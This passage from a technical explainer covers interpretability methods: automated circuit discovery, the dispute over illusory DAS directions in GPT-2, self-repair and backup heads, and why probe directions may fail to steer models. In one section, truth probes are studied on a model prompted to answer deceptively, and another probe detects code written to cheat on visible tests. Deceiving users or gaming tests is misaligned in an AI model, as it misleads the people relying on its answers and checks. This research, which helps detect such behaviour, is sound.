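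Different circuits may also reflect the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for circuits 75 times on five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were. The models' task was to continue a sequence of tokens by copying what had followed it earlier. The circuits differed, even between repeated searches with equally common tokens. But connections found with one group of tokens generally helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

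When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of its components, including those the search did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Darade and Thorat avoided much of this problem by blocking individual connections, so a position could stay in the circuit while losing some of them.

### Automating the search

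Tracing paths by hand is slow because each new receiver requires another round of tests. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and patches one connection at a time with its value from a donor input. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 should continue with a number above 17, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

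Testing connections one by one takes a lot of computation in a large model. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, first discard attention heads that seem irrelevant and apply path patching to the rest, which cut the running time by 60% to 93%. A faster alternative estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in an activation:

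estimated effect = gradient × (donor's activation − original activation)

Two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation give this estimate for every activation at once. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used a more accurate version to build circuits from individual features instead of whole attention heads. Such estimates can be poor when the effect of a change is far from proportional to its size.

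Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, adapted a gradient-based search to treat the same component separately at different token positions. Without that distinction, a search could not have separated the routes for N, B and D. *MechRL* (2026) trained a reinforcement-learning agent on twelve behaviours to remove connections. The agent could then find circuits for new behaviours without starting a new search for each one.

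These methods usually score one component or connection at a time, so they can miss one that matters if another compensates when it is changed. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) instead patch sets of components together and hold some later components at their original values so that they cannot compensate. On average across tasks in three language models, removing the circuits they found disrupted the intended task more, relative to other tasks, than removing circuits found by gradient-based searches.

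## GPT-2 choosing a name: interventions that find too much or too little

In models larger than Darade and Thorat's, an intervention can mislead in two ways. It can change the output through a direction that the model does not normally rely on, or it can remove a component largely responsible for the output and leave the output almost unchanged. Researchers found both problems while studying how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

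The right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who introduced path patching for this task, tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They measured the model's preference by the difference between the two names' logits. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the tokens. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, or odds of about 35 to 1. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Reported accuracy varies between studies, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%.

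### How the model finds the name

Wang and colleagues traced the choice to 26 attention heads. With layers numbered from 0, the main steps are:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. At the last token, four heads in layers 7 and 8 pick up this information. They are called S-inhibition heads because they steer later heads away from the subject, "John".
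3. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was 0.4%.

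The S-inhibition heads send information about the repeated name and its position, but position has the larger effect. The repeated name comes either first or second in the opening clause, so its position is a feature with two values, and a single direction could hold it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) searched for that direction.

### Distributed alignment search

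They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by training it to change the output. The donor for our sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store" but is otherwise the same. The position signal steers the name movers away from the second name in the original and away from the first in the donor. Transferring only this signal from the donor to the original should therefore steer them away from "Mary", so that the model answers "John".

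DAS starts with an arbitrary direction v of length 1. It replaces the activation's position along v with the donor's, as Arora and colleagues did in *CausalGym*, then runs the rest of the model as usual. Gradient descent adjusts v, but not the model's weights, to make the model give the intended answer as strongly as possible. DAS can also search for a subspace with several directions.

Makelov and colleagues showed that this kind of replacement can produce a false positive when the direction is a mixture of a dormant direction and a causally disconnected one. Neither kind of direction can produce a false positive on its own.

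### Two ineffective directions that work together

Their toy network takes a number x, stores it as (x, 0, x) and computes its output with the weights (0, 2, 1):

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is causally disconnected. Unit 2 is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed, so it is dormant. Unit 3 carries the input to the output.

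Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch it with values from a run on x′ = 5, whose hidden state is (5, 0, 5).

| What we replace | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Position along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The patch produces (3, 2, 1) by moving the original run to the donor's position along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The original is at 1/√2 and the donor at 5/√2, so the patch moves the original by 4/√2 in that direction, which adds 2 to each of the first two units. The difference in position comes entirely from unit 1, but the patch spreads the change over units 1 and 2, and unit 2 affects the output. The output becomes 5, the same as if we had replaced unit 3.

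An equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions has the largest effect. If *v* is *a* times the disconnected direction plus *b* times the dormant one, the patch moves the activation along the dormant direction by *ab* times the difference between the runs. Since *v* has length 1, *a*² + *b*² = 1, and *ab* is largest when *a* and *b* are equal. Training a direction to have as much effect as possible therefore favours such mixtures.

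### The name task in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden units and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so the nullspace of its output weights has at least 2,304 dimensions. Changes to the hidden activations within that nullspace don't affect the MLP's output.

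They trained one direction on these hidden units and another on the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. For each patch, they measured

share of preference removed = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before)

At 100%, the model is indifferent between the names, and above 100% it prefers the donor's answer.

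To check whether a direction was illusory, they split it into a part inside the nullspace and a part outside it, then patched along only the outside part. If the original patch worked by changing information the model uses, removing the nullspace part, which the model doesn't use, should make little difference.

Every direction in the residual stream is visible to at least one later component. In the GPT-2 experiment, a direction counted as connected if it lay in the 192 dimensions that the three name mover heads read to determine where they attend.

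| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part outside the nullspace | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part read by the name movers | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in this test, while the MLP direction lost most of its effect. Replacing the entire MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the original answer. Similarly, in the toy network, patching along a mixture of units 1 and 2 changes the output, but replacing both units together does not.

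They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction, which had an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore not evidence that training gave the MLP a feature for name position. Both ingredients are common. The MLP's hidden units vary with the order of the names because its input does, and some of that variation falls in the nullspace. There is also nearly always some combination of hidden units that would push the residual stream the right way, even if the model never activates it. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect these directions in most MLPs that lie between two components exchanging a feature.

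The same problem may affect attempts to edit facts. They trained directions that made a larger model, GPT2-XL, complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and these also stopped working without their nullspace part. They also showed that a common editing method, which changes an MLP's output weights, is often nearly equivalent to such an intervention. This could explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

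### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Some of them had developed DAS, and they regard these directions as genuine discoveries about how a network represents information.

They also argue that the nullspace test can reject a good direction. Their example is (0, 0, 1) in the toy network, which is simply unit 3. The readout (0, 2, 1) ignores any movement along (0, −1, 2), so part of (0, 0, 1) lies in its nullspace:

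(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

Patching with only (0, 0.4, 0.2), the part outside the nullspace, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the direction counts as an illusion, even though it carries the signal.

The result of 1.8 depends on leaving that part at its shortened length of about 0.45, although this kind of patch assumes a direction of length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is 5 and the direction passes. Wu and colleagues say that the original code does rescale the parts and that this makes the problem worse. In the toy network, rescaling removes the problem, but the test is still unreliable because (1, 1, 0)/√2 then also gives 5 and passes. The toy network has only one output, so everything outside the nullspace lies along a single direction, and rescaling erases the difference between the two cases. The test may work better in GPT-2, where the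 MLP writes to 768 dimensions, but the toy network provides no evidence that it does.

Wu and colleagues also object more generally that there is no reason to expect a faithful description of a network's activations to leave out the nullspace. When the toy network's input changes, units 1 and 3 change together, although nothing uses unit 1's output. Activations in real networks also vary in directions that later layers ignore.

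Their other objection is that the effect is small. The MLP directions changed at most 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that the share of preference removed can exaggerate an effect. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes half of the preference but barely changes the model's behaviour.

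GPT-2 starts from a much stronger preference, however. Removing 46.7% of it typically lowers the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, a substantial change even if the answer stays the same. A component can also contribute to the preference even if intervening on it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues trained a separate direction on each attention head in layer 8, and none changed any answers, although two of those heads are S-inhibition heads. A direction trained on the layer's combined attention output succeeded about 48% of the time. Several components can each shift the preference without any one being enough to reverse it.

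Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only insert a particular answer. This problem does not apply to the name task, where the test sentences were new.

### What remains in dispute

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, the best direction in the residual stream succeeded about 70% of the time and the best one in the MLP about 4%. They also agree that mixed directions are probably common in MLPs, but they disagree about whether such a direction represents anything.

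The toy network shows why this is hard to settle. We can describe its first two units with new coordinates, p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The output is then

√2 p − √2 q + h₃ = x − x + x

In this description, p and q each hold a copy of the input, and their effects cancel. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes p but not q, so their effects no longer cancel. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, so no experiment can distinguish them.

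Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network. But they argue that attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 do different kinds of work, so it makes sense to treat each MLP as a unit. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would contain strong signals that cancel almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues would consider a convincing example of such hidden signals interesting in itself.

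Whichever description one prefers, patching the whole MLP is the better test of whether the model relies on it in ordinary sentences. This patch gives every hidden unit the value it would have in the donor sentence, so any cancellation happens as usual. It did not move the answer towards the donor's, which is good evidence that the MLP makes no net contribution through name position, whatever effect its individual directions could have. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, since everything the model carries forward at that position passes through it. They also recommend checking any direction it finds with other experiments.

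### Activations that no input produces

The toy network could never produce the patched state (3, 2, 1) on its own, because unit 2 is always 0 and units 1 and 3 are always equal. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined how often interventions create such states and when they matter.

Combining parts of two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a network's activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Taking the horizontal coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the vertical one from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues proved that the same problem arises for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. In experiments on language models, they found that three methods moved activations away from their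 natural distribution: DAS, adding the difference between two averages, and rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes them as combinations of a few learned features.

A patch that creates a combination of activations the model never normally produces may do no harm. A change in the nullspace of the next weight matrix does not affect that matrix's output. If later layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 3 to 1 also makes no difference, even if 1 never normally occurs with the other activations present. But a change that is harmless for one claim can be harmful for another, so Grant and colleagues judge each intervention by the claim it is meant to support.

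Their example of harm is a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. It has four activations, h₁ to h₄, followed by three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs A if the units add up to more than 0. We turn a B into an A by adding the average A minus the average B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

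| Example | Activations | Units 1, 2 and 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched examples become A, but the first changes class only because of unit 3, which no natural example activates, so we learn nothing from it about how the network recognises an A. The second at least changes class through unit 1, which the network also uses for a natural A.

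An unnatural activation can also have an effect only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended this network with a third class, C, and let unit 3 count towards it. After the patch, a contextual signal normally too weak to produce a C did produce one. A researcher who had tested the patch only in contexts with a weaker signal would have missed this.

### Keeping patched activations natural

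Their remedy adds a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patch, they collect natural activations that have the intended values of the features, average them to get h_nat, and penalise the distance between this average and the patched activation h′:

loss = DAS loss + ε × [½ ‖h′ − h_nat‖² − ½ cos(h′, h_nat)]

Here ε sets the strength of the penalty, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

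In the first toy network, the natural state for an input of 5 is (5, 0, 5). Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), patching unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5), and patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2 gives (5, 0, 5). All three patches produce an output of 5, but the penalty favours (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction along which the network's activations naturally vary. Half of that direction's squared length comes from unit 1, which does not affect the output, so the remedy is consistent with Wu and colleagues' view that a good direction need not avoid the nullspace.

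In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making DAS less accurate. Grant and colleagues also used artificial data with ten classes to test a version that applies the penalty separately to each feature's subspace. The distance between the patched and natural distributions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions trained this way on some of the classes also worked better on the others.

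They acknowledge that they cannot reliably distinguish harmful deviations from harmless ones, and that they tested the version for separate subspaces only in simple artificial settings. The target can also be unnatural, because it is an average. In the network with classes A and B, the average of the two natural A examples is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Its units add up to 0, so the network would not classify it as an A.

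### Heads that take over

Removing a component can make it look less important than it is. Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers they had identified, all at once, by replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences containing three unrelated names. These heads had the largest direct effect in favour of the right name, yet the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now copied the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, and two had attended to both names equally.

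Anyone who looked only at the output would have concluded the name movers hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. So dropout isn't necessary for this compensation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the right answer.

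Some of the compensation came from MLPs that normally reduce the leading answer's score. When an attention layer stopped promoting that answer, these MLPs reduced its score less. In the middle layers, the two kinds of response together restored about 70% of the lost logit. For layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

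Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this also happens with single heads and ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, which is what it adds to the right token's logit without the help of later components, with what happens when they replace its output:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens, it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head.

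### Compensation without a backup

Part of this repair involves no other component taking over. Before the output layer, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing else after it, Rushing and Nanda derived

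change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S and S′ are the sizes of the stream before and after the removal. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, although no later head or MLP has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they consider this figure only a rough guide.

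They also traced some of the repair to a few neurons that usually oppose the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also copy names in more general text, so they probably aren't spares that act only when the name movers fail. Perhaps several heads respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and the first to act usually stops the others from responding. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names too. Not every kind of head seems to have backups like these.

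Another form of compensation occurs between neighbouring layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. This happens in normal operation and develops during pretraining. When the researchers removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer sometimes added part of it back, especially early in the model. They caution that removing the whole contribution creates states the model never normally encounters. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

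Patrawala and colleagues found directions in which one layer almost completely cancelled the previous layer's contribution. This complicates the interpretation of probes in other models, because a probe could read a feature between two such layers even though the second layer would erase it.

### How to detect compensation

If a component's direct effect is much larger than the change caused by removing it, something has probably compensated. To find out what, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after the removal. Here is how this might look for the name task, with invented numbers for the contributions to the logit difference:

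| Component | Before removal | After removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Backup heads | 0.2 | 1.4 | +1.2 |
| Components that oppose the answer | −0.7 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Everything else | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.3 | −0.2 |

The individual changes show that the name movers contributed 2.0, but the total falls by only 0.2 because other components compensated for the other 1.8.

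This comparison can miss compensation for components that act mainly through later ones. The S-inhibition heads, for example, matter because they influence where the name movers attend, so their direct effect is a poor measure of their importance. Researchers can use path patching for these components instead. Rushing and Nanda also recommend keeping the normalisation factor fixed and not replacing outputs with zeros, because zeroing can change the size of the residual stream considerably.

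Removing several components together can also reveal a backup. Hu and colleagues describe a comparable experiment on an area of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced this area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the end of the waiting period. This suggests that each side can restore the other.

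Wang and colleagues used this idea to test whether their circuit was complete. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two. If the circuit includes every head that matters, both should get worse by about the same amount. If it leaves out a backup, the full model should do better. The two differed little when the removed heads were a random set or one whole group, such as the name movers. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09 in the logit difference, or 87% of its original value. So the circuit, even with eight backup heads, does not account for everything the model can do when some of its heads are removed.

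An ordinary ablation tests whether a model can do without a component, not whether the intact model uses it. GPT-2 can largely do without its name movers, but changing what they send to the output while holding the other heads fixed substantially weakens its preference for the right name, which shows that the intact model uses them.

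## Truth and other concept directions: which part of a readable direction drives the output

In the GPT-2 experiments, a direction trained to change the output could work through a part that the model does not normally rely on. Much of a direction trained to read a concept, by contrast, may help the probe but have little effect on the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a truth probe's direction that drives the output.

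Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model with 9 billion parameters, was prompted to answer deceptively and replied "True" or "False" to factual statements about cities, inventors, chemical elements and similar subjects. At layer 20, the probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so at least part of the direction affects the output.

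### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari and colleagues divided the direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary, with most weights at zero. Their dictionary had 16,384 directions, which researchers call features because many respond to a recognisable property.

If dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its weight on the current input, then

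h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

and the score of a probe with direction w is

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

The researchers ranked all the features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how close a feature lies to the probe's direction. They also ranked them by gradient, which estimates how much a small change in fᵢ would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False".

The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features and 22 of their top 200. Chance would give fewer than 3 shared features even in the top 200, but most of the features closest to the probe were still not among those the output was most sensitive to.

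Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap was narrower, with removal changing 12.2% of the answers for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

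They also compared several ways of choosing 16 features, averaging over five runs:

| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
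| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The method in the first row ranks features by both how active they are and how close they lie to the probe. It uses no information about the model's output, yet its 16 features changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction did. They also shifted the probe's score the most. So the probe did point to features that affect the output, and the mistake was ranking them by closeness alone.

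In a run on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The deceptive instruction had already reduced accuracy to 40%, and removing the features reduced it to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features supply evidence for "True". But if the features are active on both true and false statements, removing them could push every answer towards "False" even if the model didn't use them to tell true statements from false ones. Copying their values from a true statement into a similar false one would be a better test.

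The method also depends on the dictionary capturing the signal the probe uses. For a second probe, which detects code written to cheat on visible tests, the rebuilt activations preserved only 26% of that signal. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the rebuilt activations and almost none on the real ones.

### Why the best probe can be a poor direction to push

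Tiwari and colleagues left out another truth probe, a logistic regression trained without any penalty on large weights, because the set of features it used was not stable. When they added penalties of different strengths, its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the strongest penalty changed almost all of its 30 most important features. A probe can read a concept about equally well from many directions, and nothing in its training favours the ones that affect the output.

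Suppose a network stores a concept z, which is +1 or −1, in two noisy units. The first holds z + n and the second holds n, where n is a small random number unrelated to z. The output is the sum of the units, z + 2n, so it mostly depends on z. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels the noise and gives exactly z. But steering along the probe's direction adds to the first unit and subtracts the same amount from the second, so the output doesn't change. A researcher would find that the probe reads z perfectly and that steering has no effect, even though the network uses z.

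The average activations for z = +1 and z = −1 differ only in the first unit. Pushing the activations along that difference changes the output.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ

Here δ is the difference between the averages, Σ records how activations vary among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. The direction corrects heavily for this variation when λ is small, and is just δ when λ is very large. In the two-unit network, if a is the variance of n, the formula gives (a + λ, −a). A λ near 0 gives the perfect probe, and a very large λ gives the first unit alone. At λ = a, a push of length 1 along the resulting direction has 45% of the effect of an equal push along δ.

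The researchers tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They adjusted the strength of each push so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to δ than the best direction for reading. The same held in 59 of 60 cases when they repeated the comparison at ten depths.

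For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of δ. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as δ. A direction between the two steered better than either, but much of that advantage disappeared when the texts used for reading and steering matched. These directions come from a formula, so the result may not carry over exactly to probes trained in the usual way. On *CausalGym*'s grammar tasks, a trained probe's direction had a larger effect than the difference between averages.

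The difference between averages can also fail to steer a model as intended. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 2-2B-it, a small model that often invents answers about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference between its average activations for real and invented names separated the two perfectly, but pushing along that direction made the model refuse less often. A second direction, built from the output weights of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", also detected invented names almost perfectly, and pushing along it cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Although the two directions were nearly equal as detectors, they were about 83 degrees apart and had opposite effects on the output.

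Galeone and colleagues then turned the second direction 15 degrees towards one that promotes refusal words. On 30 questions about plausible but made-up things, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", refusals rose from 13% to 60%. The turn itself may have contributed little to this rise, because the 13% was measured without any push. In a smaller test on 20 easier questions, the model refused 85% of the time with the original direction and 90% with the turned one.

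The angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction did not predict whether a behaviour is easy to steer, although the researchers had hoped it would. When they built the two directions independently, the directions were nearly perpendicular even for output formatting, which was easy to control.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) work out what determines the effect of a push. They represent a concept by a set of tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and measure how much a push raises those tokens' total probability.

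Let pᵢ be the model's probability for token i, and let rᵢ be 1 if the token belongs to the concept and 0 otherwise. The concept's total probability is then the sum of rᵢpᵢ. A small push v on the activations changes the logits by approximately

u = Jv

where the matrix J records how sensitive each logit is to each activation. Turning logits into probabilities makes the tokens compete, so a token gains only if its logit rises by more than the average:

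change in pᵢ ≈ pᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

where ū is the average of all the uᵢ, weighted by probability. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

change in the concept's probability ≈ Σ pᵢrᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

This sum is the covariance of r and u, again weighted by probability. A covariance equals two standard deviations multiplied by a correlation, so

change ≈ SD(u) × SD(r) × Corr(r, u)

Shafran and Geva give each factor a name:

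- **Capacity**, SD(u), measures how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. It is zero if every logit rises equally or none moves.
- **Responsiveness**, SD(r), measures how far the context leaves room for the concept to become more likely. If q is the concept's total probability, it equals √(q(1 − q)). It is largest at q = 0.5 and close to zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain.
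- **Alignment**, Corr(r, u), measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the push suppresses the concept.

For example, suppose a model is about to name a colour, with a probability of 0.5 for "green" and 0.25 each for "blue" and "red". The concept is "green", so responsiveness is 0.5. Four small pushes have these effects:

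| Change in the logits of green, blue, red | Capacity | Alignment | Change in the probability of "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | +0.05 |
| +0.101, +0.099, +0.099 | 0.001 | 1 | +0.0005 |
| 0, +0.14, −0.14 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.05 |

The second push raises all three logits almost equally, so the probabilities hardly change and its capacity is near zero. The third has as much capacity as the first, but it only shifts probability from "red" to "blue".

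If the context gives "green" a probability of only 0.0001, responsiveness is only 0.01, and the first push raises the probability of "green" by about 0.00002. Part of this drop comes from capacity, which also falls because it weights each token by its probability. The factors are therefore not entirely independent. The formula is an approximation that holds for small pushes.

### Sensitivity in about 1% of the dimensions

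Shafran and Geva tested the three factors with 50 concepts in four models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each concept, they collected sentences that expressed it and treated any token in them that never appeared in neutral sentences as one of the concept's tokens.

The models' outputs were sensitive to only a small part of the activation space. The researchers measured this with an effective number of directions, which is 1 if a single direction accounts for all the sensitivity and equals the number of dimensions if they all matter equally. The median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the dimensions. Moving the activations along the remaining directions can still affect the output somewhat, particularly if the move is large.

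Both the sensitive directions and the best direction for promoting a given concept changed with the context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts were almost at right angles, and a direction that was best in one text kept less than a tenth of its alignment in another. In later layers, it kept at most 40%.

The position of the push also matters. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", pushing towards "green" at the earlier word "green" had an estimated effect 3.2 times larger than at the last word. The last word had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

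To see how the factors combine, the researchers pushed along the difference between averages in 16,000 passages of ordinary text and compared cases where each factor was high or low. Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness alone by 95%. Low alignment could make the push suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

They then trained "causal probes", which could use only the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive on average for each concept and layer. Another language model scored the steered text on whether it expressed the concept and was fluent. Compared with ordinary probes, causal probes raised the median steering score by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

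This is good evidence that ordinary probes put weight on directions that help the probe read a concept but barely affect the output. The practical gain is smaller than it looks from the percentages, because causal probes often steered only about as well as the difference between averages. A dormant direction can also have high capacity, so high capacity alone is not evidence that the network uses a direction.

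### What a failed push shows

If steering along a probe's direction fails, the model may still use the feature. The probe may have found a direction with little capacity, as in the two-unit network. The words that express the concept may be too unlikely in the contexts tested, or steering may make other words more likely instead.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts with conflicting instructions, such as one asking for JSON and another for plain text. The direction that best separated the model's internal states hardly steered it, with a success score of 0.156, compared with 0.132 without steering. Steering with the average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, raised the score to 0.530. A study that tried only the first direction could have concluded that the model did not use the information.

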